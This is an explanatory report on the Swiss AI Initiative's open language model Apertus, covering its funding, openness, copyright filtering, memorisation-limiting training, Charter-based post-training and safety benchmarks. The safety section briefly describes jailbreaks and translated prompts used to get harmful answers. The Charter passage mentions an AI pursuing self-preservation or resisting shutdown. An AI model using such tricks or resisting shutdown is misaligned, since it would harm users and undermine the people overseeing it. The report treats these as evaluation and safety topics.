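# The Swiss AI Initiative and its open language model Apertus

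## What is the Swiss AI Initiative, and what has it published?

The Swiss AI Initiative is a research programme of Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne. Its researchers train AI models on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. In September 2025 they released Apertus (Latin for "open"), a multilingual language model, along with its training code and the means to rebuild its training data. Version 1.5 followed in July 2026.

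A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The predictions depend on the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Apertus comes in two main sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights (8B and 70B). Training begins with pretraining, by far the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. After pretraining, the model can continue a passage but is a poor assistant. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and behave as they intend.

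Developers differ in how much of this they share. Anthropic's Claude is a closed model, which customers use over the internet without access to the weights. Alibaba's Qwen is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, but Alibaba does not share the training data. The American institute AI2 shares the weights, code and data of its OLMo models, so they are fully open, as is Apertus. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, gives the same examples but uses "open source" for what Apertus's makers call "fully open". Imanol Schlag, one of the three leaders of Apertus, classified the world's developers by openness in a talk, *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (2026). He listed only companies as closed, and research institutes and publicly funded projects as fully open.

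### Origins, money and governance

ETH Zurich and EPFL announced the Swiss AI Initiative on 4 December 2023, two months before the Alps supercomputer was due to go live. Alps gave them an opportunity because generative AI had made large computers scarce and a handful of multinationals owned most of them, as EPFL explained in *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI*. Christian Wolfrum, ETH Zurich's vice president for research, argued there that science had to lead the field "rather than leaving it to a few multinational corporations". He believed that independent research and Switzerland's digital sovereignty depended on it.

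Alps belongs to the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), a unit of ETH Zurich and the third partner in Apertus. Alps has about 11,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, by Schlag's count, and other scientists need it too. Midway through work on version 1.5, another project required the entire machine for about two weeks, and the Apertus team trained at night and on weekends, according to that version's technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026).

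The initiative receives public support as computing time and money. CSCS initially gave it over ten million GPU hours. A GPU hour is one chip working for one hour, so the grant equals about six weeks of a 10,000-chip machine at full load. The money comes mainly from the ETH Board, which supervises the two universities and four federal research institutes. The Board committed 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028, according to its *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. The universities and third parties add further funds. The initiative's website presents the hours and the francs together as its starting capital, although the francs cover a period that began a year later.

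The initiative has since continued to distribute computing time through calls open to outside researchers. It planned to provide 10 to 20 million GPU hours in 2025 and the same again in 2026, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. Apertus takes a large share of the public supply. Xu and colleagues write that version 1.5 had an allocation of 9 million hours over the life of the project. Oleg Lavrovsky, the project's community lead, acknowledged to Ibrahim that people debate how the initiative divides these resources.

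Swisscom, the country's largest telecommunications provider, is the initiative's strategic partner. EPFL's launch press release, *Apertus*, names it as the most notable of the partners whose contributions supplement the public funding, but gives no sum. Swisscom also has a commercial interest in the model it helps to pay for, since it offered Apertus to its business customers from the first day, on its own computing platform in Switzerland.

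The initiative began as a joint programme without its own institution. ETH Zurich and EPFL then created the Swiss National AI Institute, which now runs it. The Swiss Times reported the institute's creation on 3 October 2024 in *ETH Zurich and EPFL establish new national AI institute*. The two universities wanted a long-term national home for AI research and teaching. They also wanted to train specialists, since they estimated in their announcement that only a few hundred people worldwide knew how to build the largest models. They promised a national language model and spoke of models with more than 50 billion weights, a size Apertus 70B later exceeded. The institute's governing bodies have equal numbers of researchers from each university. Its executive co-directors are Alexander Ilic of ETH Zurich and Scarlet Schwiderski-Grosche of EPFL.

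Schlag, a research scientist at ETH Zurich, leads Apertus with two EPFL professors, Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut. Language models are only part of the initiative's work. It has five research areas for building models for particular fields, and five more on the foundations of large models, such as efficiency and trustworthiness. The fields the universities have named over the years include medicine, robotics, climate science and education.

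### The releases

Meyer and Anchisi (2025) announced the model in *A language model built for the public good* on 9 July 2025, the same week that some 50 organisations met in Geneva for a summit on open language models. The team released Apertus 8B and 70B on 2 September, having trained them on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. It published a pretrained and a post-trained version of each size.

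Apertus Mini came next, a suite of 16 small models in three sizes, from 0.5 to 4 billion weights, for phones, laptops and other modest hardware. In a talk, *Unlocking new insights in Digital Heritage* (2026), Lavrovsky dated Mini to June 2026, though the roadmap in the same slides lists May. The team made the models by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, and by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory.

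Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. In the CSCS announcement (2026), Jaggi described it as an extension of the first release, not an entirely new model. The team continued pretraining the existing weights, using 4 trillion more tokens for the 8B model and 2 trillion for the 70B. Both models now accept images and sound as well as text, but answer only in text. They have an optional thinking mode, in which they write out intermediate reasoning before answering, and can process 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. In *Apertus 1.5*, the Zurich agency Liip, which has tested Apertus in a search tool for citizens, calls the audio input experimental. This fits the team's own findings, as Xu and colleagues report that specialised audio models are still better at transcribing English.

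Version 2.0 of Apertus has been delayed. In May 2026, Schlag expected it "later this year", at up to ten times the size of the first release. By late August, Lavrovsky's roadmap listed it for the first quarter of 2027 and version 2.5 for the third quarter.

### What the team has made public

Apertus 1.0 and 1.5 each came with a technical report and many files. The table compares the two releases. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) is the source for version 1.0, and Xu and colleagues are the source for version 1.5.

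| Material | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 8B and 70B, before and after post-training | The same, plus copies from separate stages of post-training |
| Intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | Yes | Yes, the major ones |
| Training code | Pretraining and post-training | The same, extended to images and audio |
| Evaluation code | Yes | Yes, for text, images and audio |
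| Post-training data | Preparation code and the team's own datasets | The full instruction mixture, rated answers and preference pairs |
| Pretraining data | Scripts that rebuild it from public datasets | A list of public datasets with versions and licences, plus preparation code |
| Technical report | September 2025 | October 2026 |

Neither version's pretraining data is available as a single finished download. Anyone who wants it must fetch the public datasets from their original providers and run the team's scripts, which apply the filters for opt-outs and personal data. This is laborious but feasible for text. Images are harder because many of the image datasets contain only web addresses, as Xu and colleagues explain. Anyone rebuilding the collection has to download the images again and will miss any that have since disappeared.

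Before each release, testers check by hand whether the model would be useful for tasks such as building weapons. The criteria for these tests are the one thing the team withholds on purpose, because they could help an attacker. Xu and colleagues offer a report on the tests on request.

The Swiss AI Initiative released the weights of version 1.5 before the full documentation. In July it promised the technical report and intermediate checkpoints "in the coming weeks" on *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the model's page on the download site Hugging Face. A month later Lavrovsky still listed the report as coming soon. Until the report came out in October, outsiders could use the new model but could not follow how the team had trained it. Version 1.5 is now documented about as fully as 1.0, and its post-training is documented better, since outsiders can compare the model from one stage to the next.

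These files allow checks that weights alone do not. A person with only the weights can run, test and retrain a model, but has to guess at the causes of what it does. With the data, a publisher can look for its own articles in the training text, and a researcher can find out whether that text included the questions of a test on which the model scored well. Version 1.5's answers sometimes name another company as its maker. Xu and colleagues searched the post-training data for the cause, found nothing that identified the model as another company's, and now suspect AI-written text in the web data or in the reasoning examples they took from elsewhere. Outsiders can repeat that search, but only Alibaba could do the same for Qwen.

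Very few outsiders could repeat the training to confirm that the published recipe produces the published weights, because the 70B model of version 1.0 took up to 4,096 chips and about three months. The European OSAI Index's *Apertus*, an independent entry from September 2025, found the data, weights and code of version 1.0 available and well documented, and noted that a peer-reviewed paper was still missing. The entry assessed what the team had shared and did not test whether the recipe works as described.

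### Licence and terms of use

The team publishes Apertus under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including for profit. To download version 1.5 from Hugging Face, a user must accept the licence and a separate acceptable use policy, and share an email address and username with the team. Xu and colleagues say that these steps record the user's consent and let the team send updates to deployers.

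The policy for version 1.0 went further than Apache 2.0. In *Apertus*, a discussion on the forum of the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, one participant pointed to a clause requiring users to indemnify ETH Zurich and EPFL against claims that arise from their use of the model. Another argued that if someone accepts the policy, downloads the model and passes it on unchanged under Apache 2.0, the next person is bound only by Apache 2.0. These are forum members' readings and carry no legal authority. Still, "released under Apache 2.0" does not fully describe the terms that most people accept when they download the model from its makers.

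The 1.0 policy also advised users to install a filter every six months to keep the model from outputting personal data that people had asked to have deleted. Version 1.5 has no such filter, and the team instead asks users to download new weights every six months.

### A foundation, and what "sovereign" means

The makers of Apertus present it as a model for others to build on, not as a rival to ChatGPT. At the release of version 1.5, Schlag said the project was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" but about trustworthy and transparent AI that organisations could build on. Lavrovsky told Ibrahim that Apertus is a foundation for companies, institutions and researchers to adapt, not a finished product. To use it, most organisations need servers or a hosting provider, and their own user interface.

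On its homepage, *Open weights, open data, open science*, the team advertises Apertus as a model for "Sovereign AI". Schlag explains the term in a talk. A model's host sees every question that users send to it, and its developer decides its values and what it refuses to do, so a country that buys AI from abroad gives foreigners both powers. Schlag proposes that countries keep the skills and machines needed to build, test and run such systems at home. A hospital or a ministry could then run Apertus on its own computers, and no vendor could change the model or withdraw it.

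This kind of sovereignty does not require a purely Swiss supply chain. CSCS built Alps with Nvidia chips, in close collaboration with Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and Amazon and Microsoft are among the cloud providers that offer Apertus. Switzerland gains a group of people who know how to train a large model and the ability to do without any particular host, but it still depends on foreign hardware to train the next model.

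Apertus's developers have not entirely given up competing with other models. Xu and colleagues write that fully open models are still less capable than open-weight ones and that Apertus exists to close this gap. Schlag set the same goal for version 2.0. Organisations can download Qwen for free, and openness alone will persuade only some of them to choose Apertus instead.

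## Does Apertus respect the law on data and copyright?

The Swiss AI Initiative left websites that block AI crawlers out of Apertus's training data, masked some kinds of personal data and changed the training objective so that the model would not learn texts word for word. These measures mostly work, though each has gaps. It is less certain that they make Apertus lawful, because Swiss lawyers still disagree on whether anyone may train a model on copyrighted text without permission.

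### Websites that opt out

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) reports that large publishers have increasingly used it to block AI companies since mid-2023. Most of Apertus's pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public web archive whose crawler follows each site's robots.txt as it stands on the day of the visit. If a newspaper first blocked AI crawlers in 2024, its articles from 2015 may still be in the archive.

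Hernández-Cano and the rest of the Apertus team applied opt-outs retroactively. They selected the million English websites and the million websites in other languages that contributed the most text. In January 2025 they read the robots.txt file of every selected site they could still reach. If a site blocked at least one of 11 AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, they removed its text from all crawls between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8% of the English tokens in the training data and 4% of those in other languages.

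The opt-out check was strict for the sites it covered, since a site that blocked only ByteDance's crawler also counted as refusing the Swiss universities. It was otherwise lenient, because the team did not check smaller sites and treated a site with no available robots.txt file as consenting. Version 1.0 does not reflect opt-outs made after January 2025.

The filter removes a publisher's own site, but not copies of its text on other sites. Fan and colleagues, who include all three leaders of Apertus, searched an English dataset for documents that share a long passage with a New York Times article. Filtering reduced the share of such documents from 0.354% to 0.267%. Many of the remaining matches were articles that other websites had republished.

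### Personal data and toxic text

The team used pattern matching to find email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced them with neutral markers. Pattern matching works for data in a fixed format but cannot detect names, home addresses or medical histories. The team did not mask maths and code, because too many harmless strings there look like personal data.

Users are partly responsible for any personal data they process with Apertus. The acceptable use policy for version 1.0, as a participant quoted it on the Open Source Initiative's forum, makes each user an "independent controller" of that data, which in data protection law means the party responsible for how it is used.

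Toxicity filtering has more to do with safety than with data law. The team trained classifiers in nine languages to score web pages for violence and for bias on grounds such as race, gender, religion and disability, and removed the highest-scoring 5% in each language. Most of Apertus's languages have no such classifier. The team exempted two large English datasets, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, because their creators had already selected them for educational value. For the 70B model, these datasets supplied all the general English web text in the first 5 trillion and the last 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. As a result, much of the model's English text never went through the toxicity filter.

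### Preventing memorisation

A model that reproduces copyrighted text can get its developer into legal trouble even where training is allowed. On 11 November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models had unlawfully used song lyrics by nine German authors, as Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026) reports. GEMA, the collecting society that brought the case, argued that the models had memorised and reproduced the lyrics.

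Ordinary pretraining encourages this. The model gets a penalty for every token it predicts badly, so if it sees a passage often enough, it can learn the whole sequence. To prevent this, the Apertus team used the Goldfish loss, which Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues proposed in 2024. It leaves some tokens out of the penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i \,\log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

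Here *n* is the length of the passage, *x*ᵢ is its *i*-th token, and *P* is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to that token, given the tokens before it. *G*ᵢ is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 if training skips it, and |*G*| is the number of tokens that count. Ordinary training sets every *G*ᵢ to 1, while Apertus's training sets about 2% of them to 0. The model still uses the skipped tokens as context for later ones, but it is not trained to predict them at that point.

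The choice of tokens must be the same each time a passage appears. Otherwise the model would learn from the second copy what it missed in the first. The software therefore computes a hash, a number that depends only on the preceding 50 tokens, and uses it to look up an entry in a fixed table of random numbers. If the entry is below 1/50, training skips the token. (One sentence in the technical report describes the selection as random for each batch, but the report's algorithm and its analysis of failures both describe a fixed hash.)

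Training skips about ten tokens in a 500-token passage, so to reproduce the passage, the model has to predict those ten from general patterns in language. If it predicts each correctly with probability one half, it gets all ten right with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about once in a thousand tries. The protection is weaker for predictable text, where a probability of 0.9 per token would let the model get all ten right about a third of the time.

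To test the method, Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, in the training data. Some appeared once and others up to 128 times. After training, the researchers gave the model 500 tokens of a book and compared the next 500 it produced with the original. They measured the match with Rouge-L, which is the length of the longest series of tokens that occurs in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, divided by the length of the original. A perfect copy scores 1 and a copy with ten wrong tokens about 0.98, so the test also detects near-copies.

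The 70B model averaged 0.178 on passages it had never seen and 0.188 on those it had seen 128 times. Unrelated books score about 0.18 because they share common words. The researchers noticed that the model often fell into repetitive loops when it always chose the most likely token, which could have made the scores misleadingly low. When they repeated the test with some randomness in the choice of tokens, the loops largely disappeared and the scores stayed just as low.

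The team had no ordinarily trained 70B model for comparison, but it trained pairs of smaller models, one ordinary and one Goldfish, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. The Goldfish models memorised less at every size and did about as well on general tests. The 8B Goldfish model still memorised slightly more of the passages it had seen most often.

The method works less well for texts that have many slightly different copies on the web, though the averages don't show this. Of 10,672 test passages, 22 scored 0.7 or more, and all 22 came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. Copies of these works differ in line breaks and spacing. One extra line break within the preceding 50 tokens changes the hash, so training skips different tokens in each copy, and the model can learn the tokens skipped in one copy from another.

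Those works are out of copyright, but the same could happen with a popular song or a widely copied news story. Such texts are also the most likely to get past the robots.txt filter, because other sites republish them. Apertus's two main copyright protections are therefore weakest for widely copied text.

### What the filters cost

Honouring opt-outs has little effect on a model's general knowledge. Fan and colleagues trained two models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. The one trained with the opted-out sites averaged 42.5% on ten tests, and the one trained without them averaged 42.8%. Leaving out a single test reverses the order, so the two are about equal. The researchers then removed another 1,158 news publishers, again with almost no effect. They think the model picked up the same facts from republished articles and other sources, which would mean that honouring opt-outs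 does little harm partly because the filter misses so many copies.

The loss is greater for specialised knowledge. The model trained without opted-out sites did worse on facts from tables and lists and on deliberately falsified claims. In another experiment, the researchers took a model trained only on permitted text and added opted-out medical sites near the end of training. Its score rose from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions about biomedical papers, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a set of public health and science questions. They did not test larger models, and the loss may grow as more publishers opt out.

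The team also filtered the post-training data by licence. It kept only datasets that permit redistribution and commercial use, and excluded those with unclear licences or "share-alike" ones, which require anyone who adapts the material to publish the result on the same terms. Hernández-Cano and colleagues post-trained an unfinished 8B model on Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset, with and without the filter. The mean of the 13 test results in their table is 0.466 without the filter and 0.435 with it. They report that the average fell from 0.443 to 0.417, but those figures are the results of a single test, which measures social bias.

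This loss comes entirely from MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge that appears twice in the table. The score falls from 0.538 to 0.391 under one marking scheme and from 0.513 to 0.253 under a stricter one. The mean of the other 11 results is about 0.455 both before and after licence filtering. Hernández-Cano and colleagues accept the loss for the sake of responsible development.

Despite licence checks, Apertus may have been trained indirectly on content from websites that its own filter would have excluded. In the last stage of post-training, the team used sample answers written by Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, whose training data is secret.

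### Swiss law

On Swiss law, the technical report cites *Das Training von KI-Sprachmodellen mit fremden Inhalten und Daten aus rechtlicher Sicht* ("The training of AI language models with third-party content and data from a legal perspective") by Rosenthal and Veraldi (2025), which examines copyright, data protection, unfair competition and contract law. According to a summary by their law firm, VISCHER (2025), they conclude that Swiss law allows developers to train large language models on publicly accessible content, even if some memorisation occurs. This is a detailed expert opinion, but Rosenthal and Veraldi produced it in connection with a project of the ETH AI Center and are listed as advisers on the Apertus report.

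David Rosenthal set out the copyright argument in slides from October 2025, published by Lib4RI, the library of four Swiss federal research institutes. He considers training permissible in principle if the works are lawfully available to the public and do not appear in the model's output. He argues that training may not count as using a work if nobody sees the work in the output, and that the weights may contain no copy a human could perceive. Even if they do, a single work may be such a small part of the whole that it no longer matters legally. Because the argument depends so much on keeping works out of the output, the Goldfish loss is central to Apertus's legal case.

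Rosenthal acknowledges in his slides "a big divide" over whether training can infringe copyright, and the international law firm Baker McKenzie describes the same split. Some Swiss authors agree that it cannot, because no human perceives the works during training. Others argue that it can, because developers have to copy works to train on them. Baker McKenzie knew of no pending Swiss case that might settle the matter.

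Apertus may have a second defence as a university project. Article 24d of the Swiss Copyright Act lets researchers use protected works without paying for them, as the *Report of the Swiss Group* explains. But Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025*, a guide for lawyers, reports the view that training on protected works can infringe copyright unless it serves research alone. ETH Zurich and EPFL conduct research with Apertus, but they also license it for commercial use, and Swisscom offers it to business customers. A court would have to decide whether the project still counts as research.

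Parliament may settle the question first. The Swiss government wants legal certainty for both the creative industries and AI developers, and has given the task to the federal institute for intellectual property (IPI), according to the institute's *Copyright issues relating to the training and use of artificial intelligence*. By December 2025 parliament was debating a law on AI and copyright. An expert told Swissinfo that no other country's parliament was actively considering a law specifically on this problem.

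### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also applies to developers outside the EU if they offer a general-purpose AI model there. Its rules for such models took effect on 2 August 2025, a month before the first release of Apertus. Article 53 requires developers to

- keep technical documentation for regulators,
- give information to companies that build on the model,
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and
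- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training data.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The exemption makes little difference for Apertus, because its technical report already contains much of what those duties require. The other two duties apply in full. With version 1.0, the team posted a public summary of the training data on Hugging Face, along with a document on the EU's voluntary code of practice.

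The copyright policy has to respect opt-outs. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone may copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has opted out. For online works, the opt-out must be machine-readable. The Apertus team's use of robots.txt files fits this rule well, but its filter does not read opt-outs made by other means, such as metadata. German courts have not yet settled how broadly the exception applies. Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 1* (2026) contrasts the Munich judgment with a recent one from an appeal court in Hamburg, and describes the Hamburg judgment as balanced.

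The Act presumes a systemic risk if a developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train the model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, which for Apertus 70B gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴.

Using the model's exact design, Hernández-Cano and colleagues calculated 6.74 × 10²⁴, about two thirds of the threshold. By the same rule of thumb, the 2 trillion extra tokens for version 1.5 bring the total to roughly 7.6 × 10²⁴.

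Version 2.0 could exceed the limit. A model ten times as large, trained the same way on as many tokens, would need over 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The team could stay below the limit with a design that uses only some of the weights for each token. Above it, Apertus would lose the open-source exemption unless the developers showed that it posed no systemic risk. They would also have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

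### Is silence consent?

Many rights holders reject the opt-out principle. Copyright normally requires anyone who wants to copy a work to ask first, so authors do not have to forbid copying. The Apertus team instead took a missing robots.txt file as permission, even for pages published years before AI crawlers existed. Authors also cannot control the robots.txt file of a website that someone else runs.

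Within the EU, this is mainly a complaint about the law, since legislators chose the opt-out rule for text and data mining. It is stronger in Switzerland, where copyright exceptions "differ notably" from the EU's, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). Apertus's developers did not need the owners' consent if Rosenthal is right that training is permissible anyway. But if he is wrong and the research exception does not apply, the owners' failure to opt out is unlikely to make the training lawful.

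In *When media houses and AI providers clash*, VISCHER, the advisers' firm, replies to publishers that even people in the industry say training on long-published articles has done insignificant harm to Swiss media, at least where models do not reproduce the articles. This addresses claims for lost income, but not the objection of an author who wanted to be asked.

### From "compliant" to "responsible"

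The makers have described Apertus's legal status in different ways. At the launch in September 2025, EPFL said only that the developers had given "due consideration" to Swiss data protection and copyright law and to the AI Act's transparency rules. The team went a little further in the technical report, saying it had designed its filters to produce models that comply with the Act's data provisions. By June 2026 the project's homepage, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, advertised Apertus as "Compliant at Scale" and "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements".

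By November the Swiss AI Initiative had changed the heading to "Responsible at Scale" and removed the reference to the Act. The homepage now mentions "a range of innovative techniques" to respect opt-outs, remove personal data and prevent memorisation. It does not explain the change. The new wording is easier to defend, because outsiders can check the techniques in the published code, while only courts and regulators can decide whether Apertus complies with the law.

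## How was Apertus taught to behave, and how safe is it?

In post-training, the team first trained version 1.0 to imitate about four million example conversations, then adjusted it towards answers that other AI models scored highly. The model refuses most harmful requests that users make openly, but attempts to trick it succeed about a third of the time.

### Imitation, then scores

The example conversations came from public datasets, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues went through eight versions of the mixture. More than half of the examples are from multilingual and regional collections, including about 46,000 in Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. The team also filtered out names such as OpenAI and Anthropic so that Apertus would not identify itself as another developer's model.

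In the second step, the team used a method called Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO). The model, as it stood after the first step, wrote ten answers to each prompt, and a second model scored them. Any other answer to the same prompt then receives a reward equal to the share of those ten that score no higher than it does:

$$\mathcal{R}_q(x,y)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\mathbf{1}\{R(x,y_j)\le R(x,y)\}$$

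*x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, *R* its score, and *y*₁ to *y*₁₀ are the model's own ten answers. The bold **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. An answer that scores at least as well as eight of the ten gets 0.8. These ranks are comparable across prompts, whereas raw scores can be higher for some prompts than for others.

The reward sets a target for how likely the trained model should be to write the answer, compared with before:

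$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{e^{\mathcal{R}_q/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)$$

The fraction on the left is an answer's new probability divided by its old one. β controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and *Z* keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. The team divided β by the length of the answer, which gave an average of about 0.03. At that value, an answer with a reward of 1 should become about 33 times as likely as before, while one with a reward of 0.8 should become less likely because the model already writes better answers.

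Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a more common method than QRPO, learns from pairs of better and worse answers and can make the model less likely to produce either one. In the team's comparison, the two methods did about equally well on the 8B model, and QRPO did better on the 70B.

### Separating the contested questions

A reward model scores answers for general qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. This works for maths problems, but people disagree about what a good answer is on abortion or immigration, and their preferences differ between countries. The team therefore divided its prompts into 380,537 uncontroversial and 72,698 controversial ones. An existing reward model, trained on 26 million pairs of better and worse answers, scored answers to the uncontroversial prompts.

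Alibaba's Qwen3-32B did most of the sorting. When the team checked it against 800 labels from volunteers at the two universities, it matched them 73% of the time. The volunteers were unanimous on only 52% of the items, and any two of them agreed 66% of the time, so part of the error comes from the vagueness of "controversial". If Qwen labels a political question uncontroversial, the general reward model ranks the answers without using the team's own principles.

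For the controversial prompts, Qwen3-32B also acted as the judge. It received the full text of the Swiss AI Charter, a question and an answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 9. The team averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Qwen gave each one, so 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 gave a score of 7.4. Qwen then compared the five best answers in pairs, a method that had been slightly more accurate in a test. In that test, Qwen made good answers worse step by step and then had to put them back in order. The result suggests that Qwen can recognise how much it has worsened an answer, but it is weak evidence that Qwen interprets the Charter as a Swiss citizen would.

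### The Swiss AI Charter

The Charter dates from August 2025 and has eleven articles of three to nine clauses each:

1. Response quality: give accurate, useful and clear answers.
2. Knowledge and reasoning: cite evidence and admit ignorance instead of guessing.
3. Respectful communication: be courteous across cultures and languages.
4. Preventing harm: refuse dangerous requests and protect vulnerable people.
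5. Value conflicts: state trade-offs openly.
6. Professional limits: explain medicine, law and finance without giving licensed advice.
7. Collective decisions: support consensus and fair debate.
8. Autonomy: respect people's choices and privacy.
9. Long-term orientation: consider later generations.
10. Human agency: keep people in control.
11. AI identity: admit to being an AI and claim no feelings.

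The team drew on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism. Neutrality appears in a clause against taking sides too soon, and federalism in a preference for local and decentralised solutions. Another clause favours steady steps over radical change. These preferences are hard to reconcile with the Charter's requirement for neutral information, because someone who wants a strong central government or to transform the economy rapidly would dispute them.

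Article 10 addresses a common worry in AI safety, that a capable system might come to pursue its own aims. It requires that control "always remain with humans" and forbids the AI to develop or express separate interests, including "any form of self-preservation or power-seeking". Training on this article can teach Apertus to write answers that express no such interests, but scores for single written answers cannot show whether a model would resist being switched off during a long task.

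To find out whether the public shared these principles, the team surveyed 163 Swiss residents and kept the answers of the roughly 88% who passed an attention check. Participants read one article at a time and said how far chatbots should follow it. On average, 97.3% of those with an opinion agreed. Article 6, on professional limits, had the lowest agreement at 92.6%. Counting neutral answers in the total lowers the average to about 91%.

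The survey found that few Swiss residents object to any of the Charter's articles. Hernández-Cano and colleagues conclude that the Charter captures shared Swiss values, but this goes further than the survey supports. It is hard to oppose accuracy or courtesy when nothing has to be given up for them, and people in Portugal or Japan might have answered the same way. A second task, ranking the articles by importance, was more informative. Participants put knowledge and reasoning first by a wide margin and ranked collective decision-making, arguably the most Swiss article, among the lowest.

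The Swiss AI Initiative planned to let other institutions and the public revise the Charter, but no such revision appears to have taken place. The text was renamed the Apertus Charter, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), but the version 1.5 report from October 2026 still refers readers to the original release for the text.

### Borrowed judgement

In his talk, Schlag (2026) said that the team trained Apertus's behaviour "without direct human feedback" and that a variety of open-weight models judged its answers by the Charter, but the technical report names only Qwen3-32B as the Charter judge. Llama and Qwen models also wrote many of the answers Apertus learned from, and the best-scoring answers typically came from these stronger models. Alibaba's Qwen models helped choose the contested questions, wrote some of the answers and graded all of them.

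This qualifies the claim that Apertus has "open values". The Charter and Qwen's weights are public, so anyone can repeat the grading. But nobody outside Alibaba can trace why Qwen grades one answer above another, and any slant it has on a political topic can pass into Apertus.

While preparing version 1.5, Xu and colleagues on the Apertus team tried having the model criticise its own answers against the Charter. This achieved a win rate of 73.2% for Charter alignment, compared with 67.4% when Qwen was the critic, but it lowered maths performance by about 3%, and the team chose Qwen. Human feedback may soon play a larger part. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the team announced a partnership with Proton, the Swiss company behind the AI assistant Lumo, that will give the team access to feedback that users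 volunteer.

### Safety tests of version 1.0

The main test of misuse was HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests on subjects from cybercrime to chemical weapons. Its score is the percentage of attempts that get a harmful answer. Some attempts are plain requests, and others are jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into answering what it would otherwise refuse. The table also has two tests where higher is better. BBQ checks whether a model relies on social stereotypes when answering questions, and ToxiGen checks whether it recognises subtly hateful statements. The figures are from Hernández-Cano and colleagues.

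| Model | HarmBench, all | Direct requests | Jailbreaks | BBQ | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 31.9 | 10.3 | 36.2 | 67.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 22.5 | 9.7 | 25.1 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 8.0 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 66.3 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.8 | 24.7 | 41.6 | 72.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.6 | 13.1 | 10.1 | 70.8 | 86.2 |

Apertus handled direct requests about as well as OLMo and better than Llama, but it was much easier to jailbreak than EuroLLM or Qwen. It came last of the five models on ToxiGen.

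The mediocre BBQ result fits later reporting by Ibrahim (2025), who wrote in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that Apertus reproduces biases already present in large commercial systems. The toxicity filter on the pretraining data, which also targeted bias, did not prevent this. The Swiss AI Initiative also warns on the page for version 1.5 that answers may contain biases from the training data.

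Safety training often works best in English, and translating a harmful request can be enough to get past it. The team checked for this with LinguaSafe, a test in 12 languages, and the 70B model did about equally well in all of them. For crime, its scores ranged from 38.1 in Vietnamese to 44.0 in Korean, with English at 39.1 (lower is better). For fairness, English had the worst score. These results are reassuring for languages such as Bengali and Thai, but the test does not cover Switzerland's national languages, German, French, Italian and Romansh.

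The team also tested Apertus by hand, sometimes with its refusals disabled so they could see what information it contained. Its answers about weapons could look credible to a layperson, but the testers judged them no more useful than other sources that are quick to find. Apertus generally resisted confirming dangerous medical myths, though less reliably in languages with little training data. The team considered this performance better than that of other open-weight models and went ahead with the release.

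### What changed in version 1.5

Xu and colleagues rebuilt the post-training. After the example conversations, the model is now trained on tasks that a computer can check, such as maths problems and code. DPO has replaced QRPO. The model writes 8 or 12 answers to a prompt, a newer Qwen model rates their helpfulness, and training favours the best over the worst. In a short final stage, Qwen reads an answer from Apertus and writes advice on how to follow the Charter more closely. The software calculates how likely each token of the answer would be if Apertus were given this advice, then trains Apertus to match those probabilities without it.

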